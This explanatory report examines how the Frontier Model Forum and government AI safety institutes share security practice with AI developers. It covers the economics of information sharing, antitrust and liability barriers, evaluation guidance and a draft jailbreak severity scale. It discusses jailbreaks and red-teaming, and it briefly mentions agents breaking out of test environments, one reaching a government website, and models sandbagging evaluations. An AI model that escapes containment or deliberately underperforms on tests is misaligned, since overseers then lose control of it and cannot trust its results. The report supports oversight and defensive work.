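# How the Frontier Model Forum and the international network of AI safety institutes share security practice among AI developers, and whether it changes what developers do

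## The organisations and the channels between them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. These companies compete with each other but share many security problems. Outsiders try to steal their models, users look for ways around the models' safety training, and the newest models can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and the AI safety institutes try to spread good practice on these problems among developers. The FMF is an industry body that large American developers founded and fund. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and ten governments have joined theirs in an international network. Apart from the network's member in Brussels, none of these bodies can order a company to do anything.

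### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the FMF on July 26, 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. Those six were still the only members in June 2026, when the FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He also testified that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole, 2026). Under US tax law, the FMF is a non-profit business association rather than a charity. Member firms fund it through fees and fill its operating board, and it does not lobby.

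The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The work centres on large threats to public safety, chiefly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the joint founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders also promised to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, which the current mandates omit. They promised secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies and governments too. The private channel that the Forum now runs is based on an agreement its member firms signed in March 2025.

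The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page asks for proof that a firm can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of commitment to safety, and a willingness to contribute. The FMF counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year, so a firm some months behind the leader can still qualify. Even so, several prominent developers are not members, including xAI, which makes the Grok models, and every Chinese company.

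### The institutes and their network

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea then announced plans of their own, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The institutes do research, test models in cooperation with the companies, and write guidance, three jobs that governments rarely give to one body. According to CSIS, governments combined them because AI was developing quickly and many scientific questions were open, so they needed their own experts for each job.

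The two oldest institutes have both changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one, part of the federal standards agency NIST, opened as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a pivot away from "safety". In its announcement, the Commerce Department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. On September 29, 2026, the president ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI then became CAISSI,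 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most documents from 2025 and 2026 use the name CAISI.

The centre kept much of its role after it was renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. But its priorities changed, and a March presentation from NIST (2026) listed the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, and competition with China, alongside secure deployment and protection from adversaries.

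The international network grew out of a summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) on May 21, 2024. The signatories said that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents, and that they aimed to form a network. Six months later, in San Francisco, the institutes launched it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed in Seoul, and Germany and Italy, which had signed, took part only through the EU.

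The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) was founded on a non-binding mission statement that sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. The plan for each area is qualified with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed at the time that the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and was better thought of as a gathering than as an entity in its own right.

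Members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator and has held the role through 2026. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI's aims in the Network include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

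Most of these institutes advise and test. The exception is the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, so companies have a legal reason to answer its questions. Australia may come closer to this arrangement. In November 2026 its government announced plans for binding rules on frontier developers. A new regulator would enforce them while the Australian institute supplied technical expertise, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's analysis, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

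China is not a member of the network, although its companies work close to the frontier. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist including the Chinese government, and suggested that individual Chinese scientists or university centres might take part with lesser status. They also proposed observer status for AI companies, because full membership could let the industry capture the institutes, or make it look as if it had.

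### Three channels

Only companies belong to the FMF and only governments belong to the Network, so confidential information passes between the two groups only where a single company has made an agreement with a single institute. CAISI extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release.

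Who learns of a weakness depends on these channels. Suppose AISI finds a way to defeat the protections on one company's model and tells that company under their agreement. If the technique also works on a rival's model, the rival learns of it only if the first company shares it through the FMF, or if AISI also has an agreement with the rival and tells it directly. Other governments learn of it only if AISI decides to tell them. Adan and colleagues wrote that an institute might hesitate because companies may be less willing to submit models for testing if they expect the results to be shared, and because a result about cyberattacks may touch on national security. xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI but is not a member of the FMF, would not hear what the six member firms told one another.

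Developers and the institutes also have looser contacts. Developers attended the Network's San Francisco meeting as guests, and industry representatives came to the meetings in San Diego and Seoul. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the San Francisco launch records a $1 million contribution to the Network's research agenda from the AI Safety Fund, which frontier developers and philanthropies jointly support. Separately from the Network, NIST runs a consortium of more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). FedScoop found no public record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so there is little to judge it by.

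Several newer arrangements overlap with these organisations and channels. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. That month The Information and The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a standards body. The companies want to model it on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). In November six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which BetaKit covered in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, Google and Meta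 did not sign. All of these arrangements are too recent to have had much visible effect on what companies do.

### What counts as security practice

"Security" here covers four kinds of work. One is protecting the model itself from theft and manipulation. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An attacker might instead tamper with the weights or the training data so that the model misbehaves later. In adversarial distillation, a slower route to something like theft, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model without permission. Meserole told Congress that the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards.

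The second kind of work is making safeguards resist attack. Safeguards are the measures meant to stop people misusing a model, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model ignore them. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system or letting others attack it. Rival firms also need a common way of judging how bad a jailbreak is. The FMF published a draft scale for this in November 2026, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Each jailbreak gets a score from zero to three on four points: how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Capability matters most, since a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools already offer scores zero on that point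 and is left to the firm's ordinary procedures.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the third. Developers and institutes try to establish, ideally before release, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Testers adjust prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what the model can really do, a practice called capability elicitation. *Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from the Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES), warns that poor elicitation can make a model look much weaker than it is. Too much elicitation can overstate its abilities by fitting the setup too closely to the test.

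The fourth kind has become urgent only recently. An AI agent is a model that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Testers must give an agent these tools to see what it can do, but they must also keep it from reaching systems outside the test, and in 2026 they sometimes failed to do so.

The two bodies cover the four kinds of work unevenly. The more than $11 million pledged at the Network's San Francisco launch was for work on synthetic content such as deepfakes, and the Network's first guidance document covers neither safeguard testing nor agent testing. The FMF's mandates fit the four kinds more closely, but its agreement covers only six firms.

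### Sharing, reporting and response

Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge before anything has gone wrong. For example, one FMF member might describe a new jailbreak to the other five so that they can check their own models.

Incident reports go to an authority after a defined event has happened. For example, Australia proposed rules in November 2026 that would require frontier developers to notify the government rapidly of incidents, with significant penalties for firms that do not comply. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website, and the government called the company's disclosure inadequate.

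Incident response is what the organisation itself does about the event. In October 2026 CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act outside their bounds during training or testing. NIST lists the document as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, a developer following it would watch for unexpected activity, stop it, and confirm the agent was contained before letting it resume work. Telling the government is the last of the document's five phases, so a good response may include a report.

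A report creates a record that an authority can compare with what the company did next, while sharing among rivals may leave no public record even when it works. Around 400 scientists called in October 2026 for an international body that would keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually open it to the public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Neither the FMF's three mandates nor the Network's four areas of work provide for such a registry.

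### What would count as evidence

Both groups have held many meetings and produced many guidance documents and signed agreements, but counting these cannot show whether any developer behaves differently. To show that, someone has to identify a particular change in what a company does, trace it to something that came through one of the channels, and give some reason to think the company would not have made the change anyway.

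The last condition is the hardest to meet. A developer has its own commercial reasons to fix a jailbreak, European law may require the same step that the FMF recommends, and a frightening incident can lead every company to make similar changes in the same month. Comparing FMF members with other developers is of limited help, because the FMF asks for a commitment to safety before it admits a firm, so its members may have been more careful to begin with. The exchanges most likely to matter are also the ones that companies have most reason to keep private.

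Some evidence can still show influence despite these obstacles. The link is fairly direct if an institute reports a specific flaw to a company, the company fixes it, and both publish what happened and when. A company's statement that it follows an industry guideline is much weaker evidence, particularly if the company helped write the guideline. Showing influence requires evidence that a developer took a step outsiders can check, and that it would not have taken that step, or would have taken it later, without the FMF or the institutes.

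## Why rival companies would share security information, and what holds them back

Economists studied this question for ordinary computer break-ins two decades before the FMF existed. In May 1998 a US presidential directive told officials to encourage companies that own critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), whose members tell one another about attacks and defences. ISACs are voluntary and run by industry, and many of their members compete with each other, so the FMF faces many of the same problems.

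### What sharing saves, and when it makes firms safer

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each face a fixed loss from a data breach. Each can lower the chance of a breach by spending on security, though every extra dollar helps less than the one before. If the firms share what they learn, part of each firm's spending also protects the other. A firm that hears how a rival stopped an attack does not have to pay to work out the defence itself, but it also has less reason to spend its own money on security.

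This example uses invented numbers and the simplest version of their model. Suppose a breach would cost each firm 100. The chance of a breach is 0.8/(0.2x + 1), where x is the firm's own spending plus a fraction t of the other firm's spending. Without sharing, t is zero. Each firm spends until one more unit would reduce its expected loss by exactly one unit, which happens at x = 15, where the chance of a breach is 0.20.

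If the firms share information so that 44 per cent of what each spends also protects the other (t = 0.44), each still stops spending when x reaches 15, because the possible loss is the same as before. Each spends about 10.4 of its own money, and the other firm's spending supplies the remaining 4.6. The chance of a breach stays at 0.20.

The firms would do better if they also agreed on how much to spend. When each firm spends 10.4, one more unit from either would save that firm one unit and the other firm 0.44, but a firm that chooses alone ignores the other's saving. If they count both savings, each spends about 13.2, x rises to 19, and the chance of a breach falls to about 0.167.

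| | Each firm spends | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 15 | 0.20 | 35 |
| Sharing, each firm sets its own spending | 10.4 | 0.20 | 30.4 |
| Sharing, with agreed spending | 13.2 | 0.167 | 29.9 |

Sharing by itself cuts each firm's costs by about 13 per cent but makes neither firm safer. All of the extra safety comes from the agreement on spending. A company could therefore take part in an exchange in good faith, save money, and remain as easy to attack as before. This is a reason to combine sharing with common standards, which can keep firms from reducing their own security efforts when they share.

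The result depends on how shared knowledge combines with a firm's own spending. In the example, a rival's knowledge replaces that spending unit for unit. Gordon and colleagues also gave a formula in which the two sources of protection multiply each other's effect. Under that formula, with a loss of 100 and one unit of shared protection, a firm's spending falls from 9 to about 6.1, but the chance of a breach also falls, from 0.10 to about 0.07. In another of their formulas, sharing raises the chance of a breach slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent, because the firm cuts its own spending by more than the shared knowledge makes up for. Each firm's total cost falls in every version.

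Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing raises welfare overall, but they counted only the costs of the firms that share. If a frontier model helped someone build a weapon, its developer would bear only part of the damage. Sharing could therefore lower developers' costs without benefiting the public, or even while putting it in more danger.

Firms also have a reason to break a sharing agreement. Suppose one firm in the example stops sharing while the other continues. The firm that stopped spends only 8.4, and its total cost falls to 28.4, lower than under either form of cooperation. Its partner goes back to spending 15. Gordon and colleagues proved that if each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. When a firm shares more, its rival spends less on security, so the firm has less to learn from the rival.

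As a remedy, they suggested that the exchange charge each member for the others' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that every member would have a stake in protecting the rest. The exchange would have to verify those losses, which would be hard in AI because outsiders rarely know which weaknesses a company has found in its own model, let alone what they cost.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by accounting for how customers respond. In their model, two firms selling competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set prices. Sharing can reassure both firms' customers and raise demand, but it also risks leaks that drive customers away. If the reassurance is strong enough, a firm that shares more leads its rival to share and invest more too.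 The incentive to share is stronger for large firms and for firms with similar products, because sharing also reduces price competition between them.

That describes frontier AI fairly well, since a few large companies sell similar products. But if cooperation on security put customers off instead of reassuring them, neither firm would share anything. The incentive to share also weakens when security costs rise with sales, as the cost of screening every chatbot message does, because each firm's shared knowledge then lets the other cut its prices. Whether the hopeful version applies depends partly on whether customers trust both OpenAI and Anthropic more when they hear that the two cooperate, which can't be determined from the model.

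Gal-Or and Ghose also gave examples of leaks. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, after claiming that CERT had passed the firm's vulnerability reports to potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

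### How the cybersecurity exchanges worked out

The early evidence on ISACs fits the more pessimistic model. In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48 per cent of companies said they notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said they notified an ISAC. Many of the companies may not have belonged to an ISAC, so the survey does not show how often members did not report incidents.

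Companies were more willing to join exchanges than to report to them. InfraGard, a similar partnership led by the FBI, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003, according to Gal-Or and Ghose. They also described mixed participation in the ISACs and uneven progress at five centres that reviewers had examined. Membership figures, including the FMF's, are weak evidence of how much members tell one another.

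None of this shows whether the exchanges reduced break-ins. Gordon and colleagues called the data "largely anecdotal", and both papers ended with calls for empirical studies. Later claims of success have a similar weakness. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), credited legal protection for sharing with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American telecommunications networks, but did not compare that response with what would have happened without the protection.

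The same law's protection expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress restored it about six weeks later. The lapse seems to have had a limited effect on actual data sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may not have needed the law, or they may have expected Congress to renew it and carried on, but six weeks is too short to tell which.

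### Antitrust law

Adversarial distillation should be one of the easier cases for sharing. A rival that copies one leading American model may not need to copy the others, so every developer has an interest in how well its competitors defend themselves. Each company also sees only some of the suspicious accounts, network addresses and prompts that point to a copying campaign. Yet Meserole, the FMF's director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

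Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as those to limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge others case by case, which makes the outcome hard to predict. Just Security described company lawyers who will not let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms without a slow review. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Companies can ask them for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

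The Just Security article is not disinterested, since its authors' institute advised the sponsors of a bill that would create an antitrust exemption. Several current and former enforcers doubt that AI companies need one, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Its current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Even OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind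 Discuss AI Safety*.

Much of the disagreement over antitrust comes from treating sharing security information and agreeing to slow development as the same activity. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The statement concerned technical data such as the signatures of known attacks, and exchanging jailbreaks looks much like sharing that data. Agreeing to delay a release or slow development is closer to agreeing to limit output, which enforcers view with far more suspicion.

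Their assurances also do not bind private plaintiffs. A lawsuit filed in the third quarter of 2026 alleges that leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Company lawyers therefore have some reason to hesitate over sharing information, even if the government would never sue.

The proposed exemption would cover both activities. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July 2026. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about six kinds of risk:

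- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

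Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. To rely on the exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. It would also need internal controls on using the information it received for other purposes. The exemption for exchanging information would not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price information. The Justice Department could still sue to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

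It is hard to know how much sharing antitrust law prevents. Just Security conceded that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies from cooperating, and a company that prefers silence for commercial reasons can cite legal risk instead. In a statement released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If Congress passes the bill and sharing does not increase, antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle.

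### Liability, secrecy and regulators

Sharing carries other legal risks. A written account of a weakness may help someone who later sues the company, and a company that receives a warning and ignores it may look negligent. A trade secret loses legal protection if its owner fails to keep it secret. Material a company gives a government agency may become public under freedom-of-information law, a fear that Gal-Or and Ghose noted in 2005. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) also lists state laws on frontier AI and disputes over who bears liability among the risks for developers that agree to slow down together.

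For ordinary cybersecurity, Congress dealt with most of these problems in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" (signs of an attack) and "defensive measures". Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises the protections. Companies may share such information with one another without antitrust liability, and may monitor their own systems for security purposes without liability. Sharing does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. The shared information is exempt from public-records laws, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes. According to Wiley Rein, the Act also overrides conflicting state law.

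According to Just Security, the 2015 Act does not cover the new risks from AI models. An attempt to break into the servers that hold a model's weights fits the Act's terms. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen probably does not, because nobody has attacked a computer system in the usual sense. The Schiff–Banks bill would fill only part of the gap. It would create an antitrust exemption, keep companies' notices of a planned delay out of public records, and let the Justice Department use those notices only when it seeks a court order against an arrangement. But it would not generally protect companies from other lawsuits, and its limit on official use applies only to the notices. FMF members exchange information about the new risks under a private agreement, which cannot change public law.

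The 2015 Act will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it again. Congress first enacted it for ten years and has since extended it for short periods, with two brief lapses. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal over free-speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

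The Schiff–Banks exemption may depend on the same defence bill. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that lawmakers had added it to the bill. On December 3 Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a Senate vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released a text, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026).

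Companies also worry that voluntary sharing could turn into compulsory reporting. In its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the FMF advised against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a new federal rule that will probably take effect in early 2027 will require larger companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. A newly found jailbreak would rarely meet the rule's definition of an incident, but a theft of model weights very likely would. A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident may wait for its lawyers to decide before telling its rivals anything.

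### What the institutes can pass to one another

Government institutes have a similar problem, because much of what they know belongs to the companies whose models they test. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed that the British and American institutes ask two questions before passing anything to the Network: whether the information might be a company's property, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. The answers sort the information into three groups.

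| Thurnherr's group | What it includes | What the institute should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed testing methods, test results for models already on the market | Decide case by case |
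| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets such as weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Keep from the Network for now, perhaps share with a trusted ally |

Leaked test results could reach a company's competitors or point a hostile government towards a promising line of research. Like Adan and colleagues, Thurnherr worried that companies would then share less with the institutes. Detailed testing methods are also sensitive, because a criminal could use the same elicitation techniques to get a model to help with a weapon.

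Thurnherr also saw a cost in sharing too much. If every institute adopted the same methods, nobody would check them independently.

Thurnherr's framework comes from reasoning about incentives, not from studying what the institutes exchange. Institutes have most reason to withhold specific, unpublished findings about unreleased models. These would also be the most useful findings for another institute to pass on to developers in its own country. Standards and testing methods are easier to share, and the Network's first guidance document, on how to run evaluations, is mostly the kind of material that Thurnherr would share freely. This suggests that the Network is more likely to influence developers by making tests more alike than by passing on warnings.

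This could change if more institutes gained legal powers. Thurnherr noted that an institute that could demand information from companies would have less need to keep their goodwill.

### Weaknesses without a patch

In ordinary cybersecurity, a shared warning about a flaw often leads the program's maker to correct the code, and every customer can then install the correction. Many weaknesses in AI models cannot be fixed this way. A jailbreak exploits behaviour the model learned in training, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. A developer can train the model to refuse the known attack or add a filter that catches it, but a reworded version may still get through. Any other company whose model has the same weakness has to do its own training and filtering.

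This changes the economics in a way that could favour sharing. Gordon and colleagues assumed that a rival's knowledge never makes a firm's own spending more productive, and called the opposite case unrealistic. That case is quite realistic for jailbreaks, because a report of one is of little use to a company that spends nothing on defence but helps a company that does spend decide where to direct its effort. In that case, according to their paper, sharing would lead firms to spend more. The old danger still applies to finding weaknesses, since a company that expects its rivals to report jailbreaks may cut its own red-teaming.

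Leaks also do more harm because jailbreaks have no lasting fix. Once a software maker has issued a patch, the details of the flaw are dangerous only to customers who have not installed it. A jailbreak that leaks from an exchange, or variations of it, may work for months against several companies' models. Developers do have one advantage over software makers, because they run most of their leading models on their own servers and can add a new filter for every user at once. But they cannot do this for models whose weights anyone can download, and Just Security noted that users can cheaply remove those models' trained refusals.

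The most reliable remedy for a dangerous capability may be to hold the model back or give it only to selected users. Unlike a software company that can fix a flaw and keep selling its product, an AI developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival with a similar model. Companies might therefore want to agree on a delay, but the 2014 statement on cybersecurity does not clearly cover that kind of cooperation.

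## What the published guidance recommends

Most of these legal and commercial risks shrink when a company or an institute publishes general advice instead of particular findings. A document on how to test a model need not mention anyone's unfixed weaknesses, and it commits nobody to a delay. The FMF and the institutes have published a good deal of such advice, and it is the part of their work that outsiders can see most clearly. Guidance is good evidence of what its writers agree on, but a developer can help write a recommendation and then ignore it without anyone outside noticing.

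### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the first in a series of briefs, drew on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the Forum's member firms. It recommended that evaluators consult specialists in the danger they are testing for, and that they test the finished product, with its filters, as well as the underlying model. It also recommended varying the wording of prompts, because a model that refuses a question about explosive devices may answer one about homemade fireworks. Evaluators should examine ordinary use as well as deliberate attack, according to the brief. When they publish, they should release some test questions and keep the rest secret, so that experts can judge the test but nobody can train a model on all the answers.

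The FMF also advised evaluators to consider measuring marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. For example, an evaluator could measure how much more dangerous information the model provides than a web search does. The choice of comparison heavily affects the result, and it caused problems in the FMF's later work.

These recommendations are sensible, but a company could satisfy most of them without changing much, since almost any large developer can truthfully say that it consults experts and considers marginal risk. Part of the difficulty was that evaluators did not yet use the same terms for their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* reported that evaluations differed substantially in method, purpose and terminology, and so proposed a first classification of the tests that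 developers run before release.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests of whether a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate serious cyberattacks, or carry out AI research by itself. It describes three common approaches, which differ in cost and in how much they can prove.

The method that takes the least work is a relative capability assessment, in which the developer compares the new model with one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. A model that does about as well as the old one can also pass if it gets the same safeguards. An error in the original judgement therefore carries over to every model compared with the old one. The method also cannot show that a model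 is safe if it outperforms all its predecessors, and those are the models people worry about most.

A developer can run a bottleneck assessment on a model. Specialists first identify the step that stops most people from causing a particular harm. If they think it is practical laboratory skill, the developer tests whether the model can help a novice complete laboratory procedures. If it can't, the developer can argue that the model would be safe enough even without safeguards, because the obstacle remains. This argument depends on the specialists having identified the right obstacle.

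A threat simulation assessment depends less on that opinion. Novices simulate a long sequence of steps in an attack, some with the model's help and some without it, and the developer measures how much more often the helped group succeeds. The FMF noted that such a study needs enough statistical power to detect a real effect, which is difficult when every participant requires time and supervision. If 8 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 20 succeed without it, the model has apparently doubled the success rate, but a gap of that size would appear fairly often by chance even if the model were no help.

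The FMF also advised developers on avoiding misleading scores. They should check that a model has not seen the test questions in training, and find out whether a low score reflects weak ability, a refusal to answer, or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. The staff who assess a model should be separate from those who build it, and someone should be clearly accountable for the decision that follows.

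An outsider would find it hard to hold any firm to the FMF's report. The FMF described it as a view of the whole field, not of any one company's methods, and allowed that any method linking evidence rigorously to a conclusion may be equally valid. Readers cannot tell whether all six member firms run threat simulations or only one does. The FMF also left out tests of whether safeguards work, monitoring after release, and assessment by outsiders. It has since published separate guidance on third-party assessment and a brief on how much developers should report about biological tests.

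### Thresholds

Developers use frontier AI frameworks to connect these tests to decisions. In a framework, a company names severe risks and sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. It then promises to test for those capabilities and to add safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. By February 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had published a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

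FMF members had reasons to write frameworks apart from the FMF's work. The FMF traced the frameworks' main components to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. All six members had published their frameworks by the time the FMF described them in its report on capability assessments, so the FMF seems to have written down what its members already did. It may have made later versions more alike, but at the time of that report they still differed in an important way. Some firms required particular safeguards once a model reached a threshold, while others required a second assessment of the remaining risk.

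The members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had not agreed on how to set thresholds. The FMF's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. Members were still working on standard ways to measure capabilities and check that safeguards work. The FMF added that deciding how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit requires a public discussion.

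The baseline matters because the newest models are usually only somewhat better than the ones just before them. Suppose five companies in turn release models that each help attackers slightly more than the best model already on sale. Each model adds little risk compared with its predecessor, but the fifth adds a great deal compared with the tools people had before the first release. A company following the FMF's advice on marginal risk could use either baseline, and could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which it chose.

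### A scale for jailbreaks

People who report jailbreaks have a more immediate need for common standards. Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the problem is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee they will act. His non-profit, FAR.AI, tests models before release for many frontier developers, so he has better access than most researchers.

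The FMF's draft scale from November 2026, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, addresses the dispute over severity. Version 1.0 covers only jailbreaks that defeat cybersecurity safeguards. Of its four factors, capability gain and capability scope together measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to find the technique and use it. Tom's Hardware described the two ends of each scale:

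| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards |
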